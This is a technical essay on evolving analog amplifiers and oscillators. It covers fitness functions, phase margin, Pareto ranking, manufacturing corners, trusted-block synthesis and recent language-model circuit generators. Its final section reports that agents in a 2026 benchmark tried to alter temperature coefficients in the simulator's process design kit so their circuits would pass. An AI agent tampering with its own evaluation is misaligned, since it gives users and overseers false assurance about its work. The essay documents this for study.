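The crude amplifier is a much better starting point than the wire, but it scores worse when the analyses are weighted equally. Adding a penalty point for any circuit with less than 10 dB of gain reverses the order. Koza and colleagues used a similar remedy, heavily rewarding the first 10 dB, which even a single badly used transistor can deliver. The fitness function for their 96 dB amplifier had the opposite fault, because gain counted for so much that bias hardly mattered.

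### Sixteen elements and five test fixtures

The chapter, from the book *Genetic Programming Theory and Practice II*, describes work in progress. The group wanted to evolve commercial amplifiers such as the LM124, which has a gain of 100 dB, and began with a 40 dB target. Commercial data sheets specify a dozen or more properties, while earlier fitness functions for evolved circuits had rarely combined as many as four. The new one combined 16:

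| Group | Elements | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Most important property | First 10 dB of gain | Large reward |
| Amplifier-like behaviour | Phase margin and a 900 kHz unity-gain bandwidth, each for both input configurations; a check that swapping the inputs inverts the output | Penalty until met |
| Single required values | Gain in both configurations, output swing, offset voltage, bias current, output with different load resistances, supply current | Penalty until met |
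| Matching a signal | Direction cosine, gain ratio, direction cosine for the output swing | Error to minimise |

Unity-gain bandwidth is the frequency at which the gain falls to 1. Bias current is the small current that flows through the amplifier's inputs, and is unrelated to the output bias in the group's earlier work.

The direction cosine measures whether two signals have the same shape, regardless of their size:

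cos θ = ∫ d(t)·g(t) dt / (‖d‖ · ‖g‖)

Here d is the difference between the two inputs, g is the output, and ‖d‖ is the square root of the integral of d². A perfect amplifier of the difference scores 1. The published test fixture has two input sources of equal amplitude, at 3 and 5 Hz. A wire from one input to the output would pass only one of those tones and score about 0.71, so its error would show in the score.

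No single fixture could measure all 16 elements. One measured gain, bandwidth and phase margin with the signal at the non-inverting input, and another measured the same three with the inputs swapped. A third measured bias current, and a fourth measured offset. The fifth measured seven elements, most of them about the shape and size of the output over time. It did part of the arithmetic inside the simulated circuit, using ideal multipliers, integrators and dividers.

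Koza and colleagues scaled every element except the 10 dB reward so that a likely worst case would add 30,000 points to the score, a value they called arbitrary. For 12 of the 16 elements, the penalty dropped to zero as soon as the circuit met the requirement, so further improvement did not affect the score. Once most penalties have reached zero, the relative weights of millivolts of offset and decibels of gain no longer matter.

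The group also gave the search more help than before. Every candidate started with a ready-made differential pair, and evolution could insert other useful groups of transistors as units. Severe penalties removed circuits that drew huge currents or had no connection to an input, output or supply. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the 16 elements would achieve without this help, starting from a bare wire.

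### From generation 0 to generation 120

In the first phase, generations 0 and 1, the run found circuits with at least 10 dB of gain and amplifier-like behaviour, including an acceptable phase margin, which is much easier to achieve at low gain. For the rest of the run, the phase margin requirement mainly discouraged changes that raised the gain but spoiled the margin, since any such change would bring the penalty back.

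The second phase ended in generation 17, when a transistor and a resistor connected the differential pair to the output and the positive supply. This core remained until the end of the run. It met none of the remaining requirements exactly, but it came much closer to them than earlier circuits had.

In the third phase, evolution added parts around the core, and the penalties disappeared a few at a time. Between generations 18 and 29, a current mirror, which copies a current from one branch of a circuit to another, helped with the gain ratio and output swing. A current source then fixed performance under different loads. Another current source brought the bias current below its limit in generation 104. In generation 113, a current mirror replaced a transistor and the offset became acceptable.

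The fourth phase reduced the remaining errors. The best circuit, from generation 120, met every requirement except supply current, which was 30 milliamps.

In a second run, the group used what they called an "arguably more realistic" worst case for supply current. The run went through the same four phases, and this time the supply current was acceptable. The only failure was a bias current of 112 nanoamps, above the limit of 80.

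The change of scale probably explains much of the first failure. If the penalty is proportional to the current and reaches 30,000 at the assumed worst case, then drawing 30 milliamps adds 90 points when that worst case is 10 amps and 9,000 when it is 100 milliamps (both worst cases are invented for illustration). An element's influence depends on how far a typical candidate is from the assumed worst case, so a common maximum of 30,000 doesn't give the elements equal influence.

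The two misses also differ in practical importance. Texas Instruments' *LMx24-N, LM2902-N Low-Power, Quad-Operational Amplifiers* (2000), the data sheet for the LM124 family, allows at most 3 milliamps for four amplifiers together on a 30-volt supply. The evolved circuit, running from the same total voltage (plus and minus 15), drew 40 times one amplifier's share of that current. Its bias current of 112 nanoamps exceeds the 80-nanoamp limit of the LM224A, a member of the family with tighter specifications, but is within the 150-nanoamp limit of the standard LM124-N.

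### What sixteen elements left out

The same data sheet shows how much a buyer can expect beyond the 16 elements. These are the LM224A's limits for properties that the fitness function did not score:

| Unscored property | Meaning | LM224A limit |
|---|---|---|
| Common-mode rejection | Ability to ignore a voltage shared by both inputs | At least 70 dB |
| Supply rejection | Ability to ignore changes in the supply voltage | At least 65 dB |
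| Offset drift | Change in offset voltage with temperature | At most 20 µV per °C |
| Offset current | Difference between the two bias currents | At most 15 nA |
| Input range | Input voltages at which the amplifier still works | From 0 V to 1.5 V below the supply |
| Output current | Current it can deliver or absorb | At least 20 mA out, 10 mA in |
| Short-circuit current | Current if the output touches ground | At most 60 mA |

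The performance with different loads gives some indirect information about output current. The fitness function also omits slew rate, the maximum speed at which the output can change. The sources in the published fixture produce only 10 microvolts at 3 and 5 Hz, which a very slow amplifier could follow. The output-swing test presumably used a larger signal, but it didn't score how fast the output moved.

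The 16 elements don't include noise, and neither do the data sheet's tables of electrical characteristics. The tables also omit phase margin, though the sheet describes the amplifiers as internally compensated for use at unity gain. A data sheet is therefore a good but incomplete source of objectives.

Temperature affects every entry. Texas Instruments' *Electrical Characteristics for LM324, LM324K, LM224, LM224K, and LM124* (1975) gives the LM124 a minimum gain of 50,000 at 25 °C and 25,000 between −55 and 125 °C. Its bias-current limit is 150 nanoamps at 25 °C and 300 over the full range. Koza and colleagues knew that such corners matter and that each one multiplies the computing time, but the load was the only one of these conditions that varied across their 16 elements.

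The evolved circuit may be sensitive to temperature in a way that would not show up in simulation. Its diagram contains five current sources, one of them set to 13.7 picoamps. If these are SPICE's ideal sources, they deliver the same current at any temperature and supply voltage, but a designer would have to build them from transistors, whose currents vary with both. The circuit met its load and bias-current requirements when current sources were added, so changes in temperature or supply voltage, which the fitness function did not score, could affect properties that it did score.

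### How much does phase margin catch?

Phase margin deserves a closer look because it is the only one of the 16 elements aimed directly at stability. It is

PM = 180° + (phase of the loop gain where its magnitude is 1)

At a margin of zero, the circuit oscillates steadily.

The loop with three equal poles described earlier has a phase margin of about +27° at a loop gain of 4, where it is stable, and −25° at 20, where it oscillates. Requiring a positive phase margin therefore keeps the stable circuit, but penalizing peaking would not.

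However, the calculation applies to only one loop, and an amplifier can contain an internal loop that the external measurement does not open. The latching circuit described earlier has a gain of 1,000 and too much positive feedback inside it. Its phase is about −90.6° where the gain falls to 1, which gives a phase margin of 89.4°, compared with 90.6° for the sound version. The faulty circuit is stable when all of its output is fed back and subtracted from the input, because this negative feedback is stronger than the positive feedback inside. But it latches if a user feeds back less than 1% of the output to get a high gain, even though designers usually expect weaker feedback to be safer.

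Koza and colleagues' fifth fixture would probably catch this fault, since an output stuck at the supply voltage can't have the same shape as the input. This is a good reason to combine a phase-margin test with a transient one.

Load capacitance also matters. Suppose an amplifier with an output resistance of 1 kilohm has an integrator-like response and one faster pole, which give it a phase margin of 60° at 900 kHz. If a user connects a cable with a capacitance of 1 nanofarad, the output resistance and the cable capacitance add a pole at 159 kHz, and the phase margin falls to about 9°. The circuit is still technically stable, but it rings for a long time after any disturbance. Varying the load resistance, as the 16-element function did, doesn't test for this.

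The operating point can change the margin too. When a strong signal raises the gain of the three-pole loop from 6 to 12, the margin falls from about 10° to −12°. An AC analysis of the circuit at rest computes only the 10° margin.

A transient step test covers some of these cases. A fast step contains a wide range of frequencies and moves the nonlinear circuit away from its operating point. It also makes a weak phase margin easy to see. In a simple two-pole loop, overshoot is about 9% at a margin of 60° and about 57% at 20°. The same run shows slew rate and settling time, but it covers only the inputs, loads and length of time that the designer chose. An AC analysis finds small margins faster than a step test but is worse at finding problems away from the operating point.

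### Weights, constraints and Pareto ranking

A weighted sum sets how much a gain in one property counts against a loss in another, and the weights are chosen before anyone knows what the circuits can do. The method is simple, and any two candidates can be compared by their scores. But if the weights are wrong, selection will favor the wrong improvements for the whole run.

Constraints replace some of these weighted trade-offs with pass/fail limits. They suit properties such as supply current, where a buyer may care only that it stays within a limit. Until a circuit meets the constraints, they are still traded off against each other according to their weights, as the two failed requirements of Koza and colleagues show. Once a circuit meets them, a safety margin doesn't improve its score, so a circuit that only just passes at one temperature scores the same on that element as one that passes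 comfortably.

Pareto ranking avoids setting an exchange rate at all. With penalties p₁, p₂ and so on, where lower is better, candidate p dominates candidate q if

pᵢ ≤ qᵢ for every objective i, and pⱼ < qⱼ for at least one objective j

Take three invented amplifiers, scored on gain and phase margin, with higher values better for both:

| Amplifier | Gain | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 dB | 10° |
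| B | 70 dB | 60° |
| C | 65 dB | 50° |

A has more gain than B but a smaller margin, so neither dominates the other. The same is true of A and C. B is better than C on both properties, so it dominates C. Non-dominated sorting puts A and B in the first front, removes them, and compares the remaining circuits in the same way, which puts C in the second front. Selection then prefers circuits from earlier fronts.

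If C improves to 80 dB and 30°, neither A nor B dominates it any longer, and all three belong to the first front. A designer might well choose C as a compromise. But C can never have the highest weighted sum, gain + w × margin, because it beats A only if w is greater than 1 and beats B only if w is less than one third. Pareto ranking keeps such a circuit whatever trade-off the designer later prefers.

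The method works less well with many objectives. If noise had also been scored and the original C had the lowest, C would have joined the first front despite being worse than B on everything else. With 12 unrelated scores, the chance that one random circuit dominates another is 1 in 4,096. In a random population of 200, about 95% or more of the circuits would be in the first front, so the ranking would hardly distinguish between them. Real scores tend to rise and fall together, which usually weakens this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

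A plain wire also benefits from Pareto ranking, because if distortion is an objective, no circuit with any distortion can dominate a wire that has none. Pareto ranking doesn't remove the wire trap, but it does prevent the wire from beating every amplifier and filling the population.

The methods can be combined. Tao, Fan and colleagues (2012), in *Constraint multi-objective automated synthesis for CMOS operational amplifier*, treated the user's specifications as constraints and minimised power and chip area as separate objectives. This makes sense if the specifications are firm, because it leaves few competing objectives.

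Researchers were evolving amplifiers against several objectives well before these experiments, as Zebulum, Pacheco and Vellasco (1998) did in *A multi-objective optimisation methodology applied to the synthesis of low-power operational amplifiers*. Biondi, Ciccazzo and colleagues, in *Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms and Pattern Search Methods for Circuit Design Problems*, later compared evolutionary searches with classical multi-objective methods on an amplifier and a filter. The evolutionary searches produced fronts with more circuits and a wider range of compromises.

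### Comparators and oscillators at Heidelberg

Trefzer used Pareto ranking on the Heidelberg FPTA. Up to half the survivors could come from the first front, up to a quarter from the second, and so on. If a front had too many members, the algorithm selected the circuits whose scores differed most from their neighbours', which also protected the best circuit on each objective. This was meant to keep partly good circuits available for crossover.

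Trefzer began with comparators, which he had already evolved with a single score. Each candidate now had three scores: the error with the inputs in one order, the error with the inputs swapped, and the number of transistors. In 50 runs of 20,000 generations, the best circuits were about as good as before, but the typical result was worse. Errors were spread almost evenly between 50 millivolts and 1.75 volts, and a few were larger. He thought the new method was converging more slowly and would catch up in longer runs.

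That is plausible, but the comparator may also be poorly suited to the method. Two of its three objectives are the same test with the inputs exchanged, and a good comparator must pass both, so there is little to gain from preserving circuits that do well on only one. At least six of the resulting circuits did perform similarly on the chip and in simulation.

Oscillators gave him a better reason to separate the scores. If the fitness function compares the output with a fixed target wave, a perfect oscillator that happens to be half a cycle out of step gets the worst possible score. Trefzer instead used six objectives that describe oscillation in general:

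- an average output near the middle of the voltage range
- variation around that average
- a large difference between the highest and lowest voltage
- many crossings of the average
- periods of equal length
- few transistors

Only 6 of 100 runs produced oscillating circuits. In some of the other 94, progress on the easy objectives, average voltage and number of transistors, didn't lead to oscillation. Even so, the 100 runs achieved more than any single-score search had on that chip, and the successful ones offered a choice of frequencies. *A Modular Framework for the Evolution of Circuits*, by Trefzer, Langeheine and colleagues, describes a separate series of 30 runs, one of which produced four oscillators, at 100, 200, 350 and 450 kHz.

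None of the oscillators from the 100 runs worked in simulation. They may have depended on stray properties of the chip that were missing from the netlist, or the simulations may have started from a balanced DC solution and stayed there.

The low success rate is only weak evidence that evolved amplifiers rarely oscillate by accident, because these searches didn't reward gain. Amplifier searches do, and gain is one of the requirements for oscillation.

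### Op amps with twelve objectives

For op amps, Trefzer combined five tests on the chip into 12 objectives, including the number of transistors. The two inputs always went to the gates of a matched pair, so evolution couldn't simply mix the input voltages. He did 50 runs with n-type input transistors and 50 with p-type. Each run lasted 10,000 generations and took about 12 hours.

Two tests had no feedback. The output had to go to 5 volts if the non-inverting input was higher and to 0 volts if it was lower, first with voltages in random order and then in a regular sweep. These tests also measured offset. The other three connected the output back to the inverting input for an overall gain of 1:

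- four voltage steps, of which the largest covered the full 5 volts, for slew rate, settling time and final error
- a 20 kHz sine wave, for phase shift and error
- sine waves at 5, 50 and 500 kHz, for loss of amplitude and distortion

Evolution also varied a capacitive load on the output at random, which the 16-element function of Koza and colleagues had not done.

Trefzer compared the results with two simple human designs that he configured on the same chip. Of the 50 n-type runs, 32 produced a circuit that was better than the human design, or at most 10% worse, on at least six objectives, and 14 p-type runs did the same. One run in each series met this standard on nine objectives, and none met it on ten.

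Counting the objectives on which the evolved circuits beat the human design makes them look better than they were, because some objectives were much easier than others. About 59% of the evolved n-type circuits and 69% of the p-type ones had less distortion than the human design, but only 2% and 4% lost less amplitude. Trefzer thought that many of them probably passed the input pattern almost directly to the output. This milder form of the wire trap gives low distortion, little phase shift and quick settling without useful amplification.

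Fewer circuits did well when he took the best candidate from each run and repeated the tests in simulation instead of on the chip. When the simulation included the average resistance of the chip's switches, 10 n-type and 11 p-type circuits came within 10% of the human design on at least six objectives. When it included only plain transistors, 5 n-type and 4 p-type circuits did. Most of the 50 candidates in each series did not match the human design on any objective.

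Finally, Trefzer took one good circuit of each type and simulated the properties that engineers normally quote:

| | Evolved, n-type | Human, n-type | Evolved, p-type | Human, p-type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop gain (not scored) | 37 dB | 57 dB | 29 dB | 65 dB |
| Common-mode rejection (not scored) | 56 dB | Over 50 dB | 45 dB | Over 40 dB |
| Phase margin (scored through phase shift) | 91° | 50° | 92° | 50° |
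| Offset (scored) | 40 mV | 28 mV | 80 mV | 20 mV |
| Settling time (scored) | 0.4 µs | 0.2 µs | 0.3 µs | 0.2 µs |
| Output swing (scored indirectly) | 2.2 V | 4.8 V | 2.8 V | 4.8 V |

Low gain is the clearest example in this experiment of a fault that the fitness function didn't measure. The human designs amplify 10 and 63 times as much as the evolved ones. Open-loop gain was not an objective because the chip had no constant resistors or lossless feedback and couldn't perform an AC analysis. The diagrams of the evolved circuits show differential input stages but no output stage to provide more gain.

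The tests did measure gain indirectly, but they were not very sensitive to differences between high gains. The open-loop sweep used 100 input values over 5 volts, or about 50 millivolts per step. An amplifier with a gain of 100 crosses the whole output range within one step, so raising the gain above 40 dB could hardly improve the sweep score. With full feedback, a gain of 71 (37 dB) leaves an error of 14 millivolts on a 1-volt change, and ten times the gain reduces that to 1.4 millivolts. Trefzer and colleagues assumed a measurement precision of about 10 millivolts for this hardware, so measurement error would have hidden most of the benefit of more gain.

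The phase objective was meant to protect stability, but it may also have reduced a property that wasn't scored. Trefzer suggested that pushing the phase shift too low could have prevented output gain stages from evolving, since each stage adds delay. The evolved margins of over 90° are more than most users need. A constraint that stopped rewarding the margin at, say, 60° would have left room for another stage.

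The fitness function didn't score common-mode rejection either, but the evolved circuits did about as well on it as the human designs. The matched input pair probably helped, because two equal transistors respond more to the difference between the inputs than to their shared voltage. Building a sound structure into every candidate can therefore protect a property that isn't tested.

Trefzer concluded that a multi-objective approach seems mandatory for complex analog circuits. His oscillator results partly support this. His op amp results are inconclusive, because he reports no single-score runs for comparison, and Koza and colleagues met all but one of their requirements with a single combined score.

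## How do designers deal with conditions too numerous to test?

However many properties designers score, each one has to hold in every condition the circuit will meet and in every manufactured copy. Designers usually test a few corners, which are extreme combinations of temperature, supply voltage, load and manufacturing variation, and add random samples of manufacturing variation when practical. They also start from circuit structures that have worked despite variation before. Evolving a circuit from scratch loses that last safeguard, which helps explain why chip companies didn't adopt the method.

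### Corners and samples

In the chapter on their 16-element amplifier, Koza and colleagues say a circuit might typically have to work from −40 to 105 °C, at 90 to 110% of its nominal supply voltage, and with a component at 75 or 125% of its nominal value. Three temperatures, three supply voltages, three manufacturing speeds (slow, typical and fast) and two loads make 54 combinations, and every analysis has to be run for each one.

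Manufacturing variation is the hardest condition to cover. McConaghy and Gielen (2005) write in *Genetic Programming in Industrial Analog CAD* that properties differ by 10 to 20% between chips and between production runs, but by only 1 to 2% between neighbouring parts of one chip. In the simplest corner models, every transistor of a given type is unusually fast or unusually slow. McConaghy and Gielen object that these corners don't cover the range of analog performance and suit only digital circuits.

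A corner that shifts both transistors of a differential pair together can't reveal a mismatch between them. If both come out 20% stronger, they still match, and the pair has no offset. But if one comes out 1% stronger than the other, the pair behaves as if its input had an extra 0.26 millivolts, which a gain of 1,000 turns into about a quarter of a volt.

One more accurate model gives each transistor eight random variables. A circuit with 30 transistors then has 240 variables, and testing every combination of their extremes would take about 10⁷² simulations. Designers therefore use Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random samples that each represent one imaginary chip.

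Passing a few samples is weak evidence that a design will work reliably. If 10% of manufactured chips would fail, the design still has a 35% chance of passing ten samples. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% would fail takes about 300 samples without a failure.

Selection makes small samples even less reliable. Suppose a search tests 1,000 candidates, each of which would fail on 30% of chips. About 28 of them will pass all ten samples by luck and get the best scores. If every generation faces the same ten samples, evolution can also adapt to those particular chips. Drawing new samples for each generation prevents this, but then a candidate's score changes from one test to the next.

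### Why chip companies stayed away

By 2005, genetic programming had evolved several patent-quality circuits. McConaghy and Gielen call this a remarkable success, but they also report that nobody in industry was using genetic programming to design topologies, and that industrial engineers would be very surprised to hear it called a success.

Their explanation starts with the cost of failure. Engineers convert a netlist into a layout, the set of overlapping shapes that make up the chip, and then into masks for the factory. A set of masks can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. If the finished chip doesn't work, the company has to go back to the netlist and pay for new masks, and the delay can hurt profits even more than the cost of the masks. A chip with a new topology is more likely to fail because nobody has experience with it.

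The commercial tools of the time automated only the sizing. An engineer chose the topology, and the tool adjusted the component values, simulated each candidate at user-defined corners, and kept the worst result for each. Engineers often ignored layout effects at first and repaired the design later if those effects mattered.

Fairly few tests can be enough because the topology already provides much of the robustness. Suppose an amplifier's gain is proportional to its load resistance. If the resistor comes out 20% low, so does the gain. Designers often replace the resistor with a transistor matched to the amplifying one, so that the gain depends on a ratio, which varies far less within one chip. They also generate one reference current and copy it around the circuit, build the circuit's two halves as mirror images, and arrange the parts with the layout in mind.

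At nominal component values, the resistor version and the matched-transistor version can have exactly the same gain. A fitness function based on a nominal simulation then gives the robust one no advantage. Human designers choose it because they know how manufacturing varies, and that knowledge affects an evolved circuit only if the fitness function or the search space includes it.

### Cheats

McConaghy and Gielen define a "cheat" as a design that performs well in the measurements but is useless on inspection, for example because nobody could manufacture it. Their example is a circuit with too many long, narrow transistors, which designers can prevent by limiting the ratio of width to length. But someone has to notice the problem, add the limit and run the search again, and the next run may produce a different cheat.

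They argue that a search with free choice of topology has more opportunity to exploit gaps in the tests than one that sizes a known circuit, partly because it has many more designs to choose from. Ten transistors have 30 terminals. If each can connect to any of ten points, there are up to 10³⁰ ways to wire them, although many are duplicates or obviously unworkable. A sizing tool works with one wiring that an engineer has already judged sensible.

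A larger space contains more good circuits too, so its size alone doesn't determine how often a search ends with a cheat. McConaghy and Gielen's other reason is more convincing. SPICE's transistor models have known errors in some operating regions, such as abrupt changes where the transition should be smooth. Designers avoid those regions and know which region each transistor in a standard circuit should occupy, so a sizing tool can keep each transistor in its intended region. In an evolved topology, nobody has decided what each transistor is for, so the search can reach a region where the model is wrong and produce a circuit that scores well because of the error.

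The chapter doesn't count how many evolved circuits passed their fitness tests but failed under conditions left out of them. Its argument is based on the researchers' experience bringing design tools into industry and on the many odd designs in the evolved-hardware literature. Odd designs are less of a problem on a reconfigurable chip, where a failed candidate wastes milliseconds, than on a chip that needs new masks.

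### The 152-year estimate

McConaghy and Gielen then estimated how long it would take to test evolved circuits properly. They assumed a run of 100 million designs, which was typical for the harder problems, with 8 corners and 10 manufacturing samples at each corner. One simulation of a design on all its test fixtures took a minute, and 1,000 machines at 1 GHz shared the work:

100,000,000 × 8 × 10 × 1 minute ÷ 1,000 = 8,000,000 minutes, or about 15 years

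Their published answer is 152 years. It follows if each simulation also includes the stray components of the finished layout, which they thought might make it ten times slower. The contribution of each assumption is easy to separate:

| What each design has to pass | Time on 1,000 machines |
|---|---|
| One nominal simulation | 69 days |
| 8 corners | 1.5 years |
| 8 corners, 10 samples at each | 15 years |
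| The same, with layout effects | 152 years |
| The same, with 300 samples at each corner | About 4,600 years |

The last row is an addition to their estimate. They call ten samples optimistic, and showing a failure rate below 1% takes about 300.

The 152-year estimate assumes that every design goes through every test. A search could drop most candidates much earlier. Suppose it first runs one nominal simulation of each design, without layout effects, and only 1% do well enough to go through the full set of 80 slow simulations. The total then falls to about 1.7 years. The 1% is invented, and the real share would probably rise as the population improved, but the example shows how much the total time depends on when the search runs the slow tests.

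McConaghy and Gielen also had some hope of solving the problem. They thought better algorithms, less computationally demanding ways of handling variation and more circuit knowledge might together speed up the search enough, and they called this a matter of "algorithm engineering".

### Would faster computers be enough?

A year earlier, Koza and colleagues were more optimistic. They listed corners as one of two obstacles to industrial use, but they also listed seven promising factors, including computing power. Their group had used five computer systems over 15 years, and the last was 13,900 times as fast as the first. Over that time, its results had progressed from toy problems to circuits that duplicated the function of recently patented ones. All 11 full runs on six such circuits had produced a satisfactory solution. They noted that some commercial simulators were up to ten times faster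 than the one they had used.

Another factor was circuit knowledge. The group had left it out of its earlier work to show what evolution could do unaided, and had begun to add it for the 16-element amplifier. Koza and colleagues also pointed out that practical component values span about three orders of magnitude, while their earlier runs had allowed ten.

They assumed that computer speed doubles every 18 months. Their longest run took 28.8 days. Cutting 152 years to that length would require computers about 1,900 times faster, which would take roughly 16 years at that rate.

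McConaghy and Gielen counter that the problem grows too, because each generation of smaller transistors brings new effects to simulate. One is substrate noise, interference that travels through the silicon shared by all parts of a chip. Simulating it took 30 minutes on four processors, 120 times the computing effort of their one-minute test. Computing power would have to keep doubling for another ten years to make up for that alone. They called circuit synthesis an "Anti-Mooreware" problem, after Moore's law, the trend behind the doubling.

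Smaller transistors also make some trusted structures unusable. Supply voltages fall faster than the voltage needed to turn a transistor on, so the supply eventually becomes too low to stack one transistor on another, a common way to raise gain. The alternatives use more power, or add stages that slow the circuit and may make it unstable.

The two trends need not cancel exactly. Some circuits don't need a simulation of substrate noise, and a designer who stays with an older manufacturing process can use faster computers without modelling the newest effects. The two groups mostly agreed about circuit knowledge, and McConaghy and his colleagues later used much more of it.

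### Searching only among trusted parts

MOJITO, the system they developed at Leuven in the late 2000s, combines circuit blocks that designers already trust. McConaghy, Palmers and colleagues, in *Simultaneous Multi-Topology Multi-Objective Sizing Across Thousands of Analog Circuit Topologies*, applied it to a space of 3,528 op-amp topologies with one or two stages. Solido Design Automation's *Trustworthy Structural Synthesis and Expert Knowledge Extraction*, a patent document, describes how the library works. It has three types of block:

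- An atomic block is a single component, such as a transistor or capacitor.
- A compound block connects several smaller blocks in a fixed way.
- A flexible block offers a choice between alternatives, such as two kinds of load.

The number of topologies in a compound block is the product of the numbers for its parts, and the number in a flexible block is the sum of the numbers for its alternatives. If an input block has two versions and a load has three, a stage made of both has six. If a second stage has four versions, there are 24 two-stage amplifiers, and a flexible block that allows one or two stages has 30 topologies. About 30 blocks were enough for MOJITO's original library.

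Mutation changes a component value or one of the choices. Crossover swaps all of one block's settings between two parents, so values that work together mostly stay together. No operation can connect components in a way the library doesn't allow.

In early runs, complicated amplifiers unexpectedly died out within a few generations, even though they could have become better than the simple ones. The complicated amplifiers have more values to set, so random versions performed much worse and improved more slowly. The group then tuned each new topology separately before it had to compete. The first checks used quick calculations from a table of 350,000 simulated transistor settings, and only candidates that passed went on to SPICE. The procedure usually took less than ten minutes on one machine.

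The group ran MOJITO with five objectives: gain, the product of gain and bandwidth, power, slew rate and dynamic range. The run took about 12 hours on 30 processor cores at 2.5 GHz. After adjusting for clock speed, 100 million one-minute simulations at 1 GHz would take nearly 2,000 times as much computing. The comparison is rough because the figure for the simulations is an estimate, but the difference is clearly large.

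In *Massively multi-topology sizing of analog integrated circuits* (2009), Palmers, McConaghy and colleagues enlarged the library to about 100,000 topologies and changed the selection method to keep more topologies in the search. With six objectives, 59 of the resulting designs outperformed an expert's reference circuit. That is only 0.3% of the designs on the Pareto front, but most designs on a front make extreme compromises, which makes them poor comparisons for a balanced reference. Still, a single reference circuit is weak evidence for a claim about human designers in general.

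### What a trusted structure does not guarantee

McConaghy later described MOJITO's designs as "trustworthy by construction". This is fair in the sense that a designer will recognise every part of the circuit, but a circuit can still fail because the search chooses the component values. Even a textbook two-stage amplifier can oscillate if its stabilising capacitor is too small.

The protection covers properties that follow from the wiring. A matched pair of input transistors rejects a voltage common to both inputs whether or not anyone tests for this, as it did in the Heidelberg op amps. Properties that depend on component values, such as phase margin, still need a test. Phase margin was not one of the five objectives, but McConaghy, Palmers and colleagues (2009) also mention dozens of constraints in *Automated Extraction of Expert Domain Knowledge from Genetic Programming Synthesis Results*,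 and these could cover stability.

MOJITO's first version also didn't account for corners or manufacturing samples. *Variation-Aware Topology Synthesis and Knowledge Extraction* (2009) describes it as synthesis under nominal conditions. Any robustness in its circuits came from the blocks they were built from.

The successor, MOJITO-R, added manufacturing variation to the search. *Variation-Aware Structural Synthesis of Analog Circuits* (2009) describes how it searches at several levels of difficulty at once, each with a different number of manufacturing corners. As an invented example, one level might use a single corner and another might use 20. New topologies can then develop at the levels where tests are quick, and the slower tests are kept for designs that have done well on the quick ones. This is similar to dropping most candidates after a nominal simulation, except that the easy and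 hard searches run side by side.

MOJITO-R also made an objective of yield, the share of manufactured chips that meet the specification. Designers can then see from the Pareto front how much extra power or area a more reliable circuit would need, and they don't have to fix the required reliability in advance.

| System | Topologies available | Objectives | Designs on the Pareto front | Different topologies among them |
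|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOJITO | 3,528 | Five performance measures | 1,576 | 15 |
| Palmers and colleagues | About 100,000 | Six | 17,438 | 152 |
| MOJITO-R | Thousands | Power, area, performance and yield | 78,643 | 982 |

Solido Design Automation finds the 15 topologies in the first row reassuring because many designers expect a couple of dozen op-amp topologies to serve most purposes. The higher counts in the other rows don't necessarily mean the search was better, because the libraries, objectives and selection methods also changed.

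### The price in novelty

A search through known blocks can find a combination that nobody has tried, but it can't produce a new kind of block. It also can't produce a circuit for a task that analog designers have never attempted, because no library would exist for that task. Koza's method can start on such a task as soon as someone writes a fitness function.

How much this matters depends on the user. According to *Novel Variation-Aware Topology Synthesis* (2009), new topologies come about only when there is no other way, when the potential gain is orders of magnitude, or when trying the idea carries no risk. Usually, none of these conditions applies to an ordinary op amp.

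*Genetic Programming with Reuse of Known Designs* (McConaghy, Palmers and colleagues, 2008) takes a middle course, allowing some novelty but tracking it, and trading trustworthiness against performance. The search rewards a departure from the library only if it improves the results. A designer can then inspect the one unfamiliar part without working out the whole circuit. That part may still owe its advantage to an error in SPICE or to a missing test, but the designer knows where to look.

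### Averaging the variation away

The same patent document describes another response to manufacturing variation, which is to combine dozens of tiny circuits so that their errors partly cancel. The search finds a small circuit whose output roughly follows the target and adds a tenth of that output to the total. It then subtracts that tenth from the target and looks for another circuit to match what remains. It stops when the correlation with the target is high enough.

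If the errors are independent, the average of 50 equal circuits has about one-seventh the error of a single circuit. The group used this method to design a three-bit analog-to-digital converter, then varied the transistors' threshold voltages in simulation to check its tolerance to such variation. Designing it took two days on one machine.

The converter would occupy an estimated 14,000 square micrometres in a 180-nanometre process, while a conventional one would need somewhat over 1,000. The group expected this disadvantage to lessen as transistors shrink. Averaging also works only for errors that differ from circuit to circuit. A temperature change shifts all the small circuits together, so the design still needs a temperature test.

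### Language models and agents

Recent systems often generate circuits with language models. *AnalogGenie*, published in March 2025, was trained on circuits of 11 types and can generate others. The paper compares it with earlier models by the variety, size and novelty of their circuits. AnalogCoder, from 2024, could design seven types of circuit, with at most ten devices each. CktGNN, from 2023, could handle up to 22 devices, and 93.1% of its circuits were new.

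In these comparisons, an unfamiliar topology counts as an achievement, whereas McConaghy and Gielen considered it a risk. Both views make sense for their purposes, because a model that only copied its training data would be of little use, but a new topology still has to work.

AnalogGenie was also the only model in the comparison that could design bandgap references, circuits that produce a constant voltage despite changes in temperature. This ability is hard to judge without a temperature sweep. A test at 27 °C alone could give a true reference the same score as a single diode with a fixed current, which produces a steady voltage at that temperature but varies by about 0.2 volts over a range of 100 °C.

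The measures reported for current systems differ widely:

| System | What it does | Reported measure |
|---|---|---|
| *AnalogGenie*, March 2025 | Generates topologies | Circuit types, size and novelty |
| *AaLLM* (2026), August 2026 | Turns a specification into a netlist with component values | Number of SPICE calls |
| *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026), September 2026 | Tests agents on six families of circuits | Legality and electrical specifications, in a separate verifier |

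A legality check can reject a circuit with a missing connection, but it doesn't show whether a legal circuit oscillates or drifts. A circuit's size and novelty don't show this either.

AaLLM needs 3 to 4.5 times fewer SPICE calls than comparable language-model systems, which leaves computing time for testing more corners. But a call can cover one condition or many, so the number of calls measures the computation used to design a circuit, not how thoroughly it was tested.

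*Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* provides the clearest reported case of a design system trying to tamper with the test used to judge it. The system is an agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs. It writes the circuit and its own diagnostic tests, simulates them and revises the design. When the researchers reviewed the benchmark for weaknesses, they found that agents had tried to alter temperature coefficients in the process design kit, the factory's set of component models for the simulator.

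An agent with permission to edit the simulator's files could make the simulated components drift less than real ones, so that a circuit can pass a temperature test without being stable. The evolved circuits in Koza's experiments could benefit only from errors already in the simulator, because their program trees only built circuits and had no access to its files.

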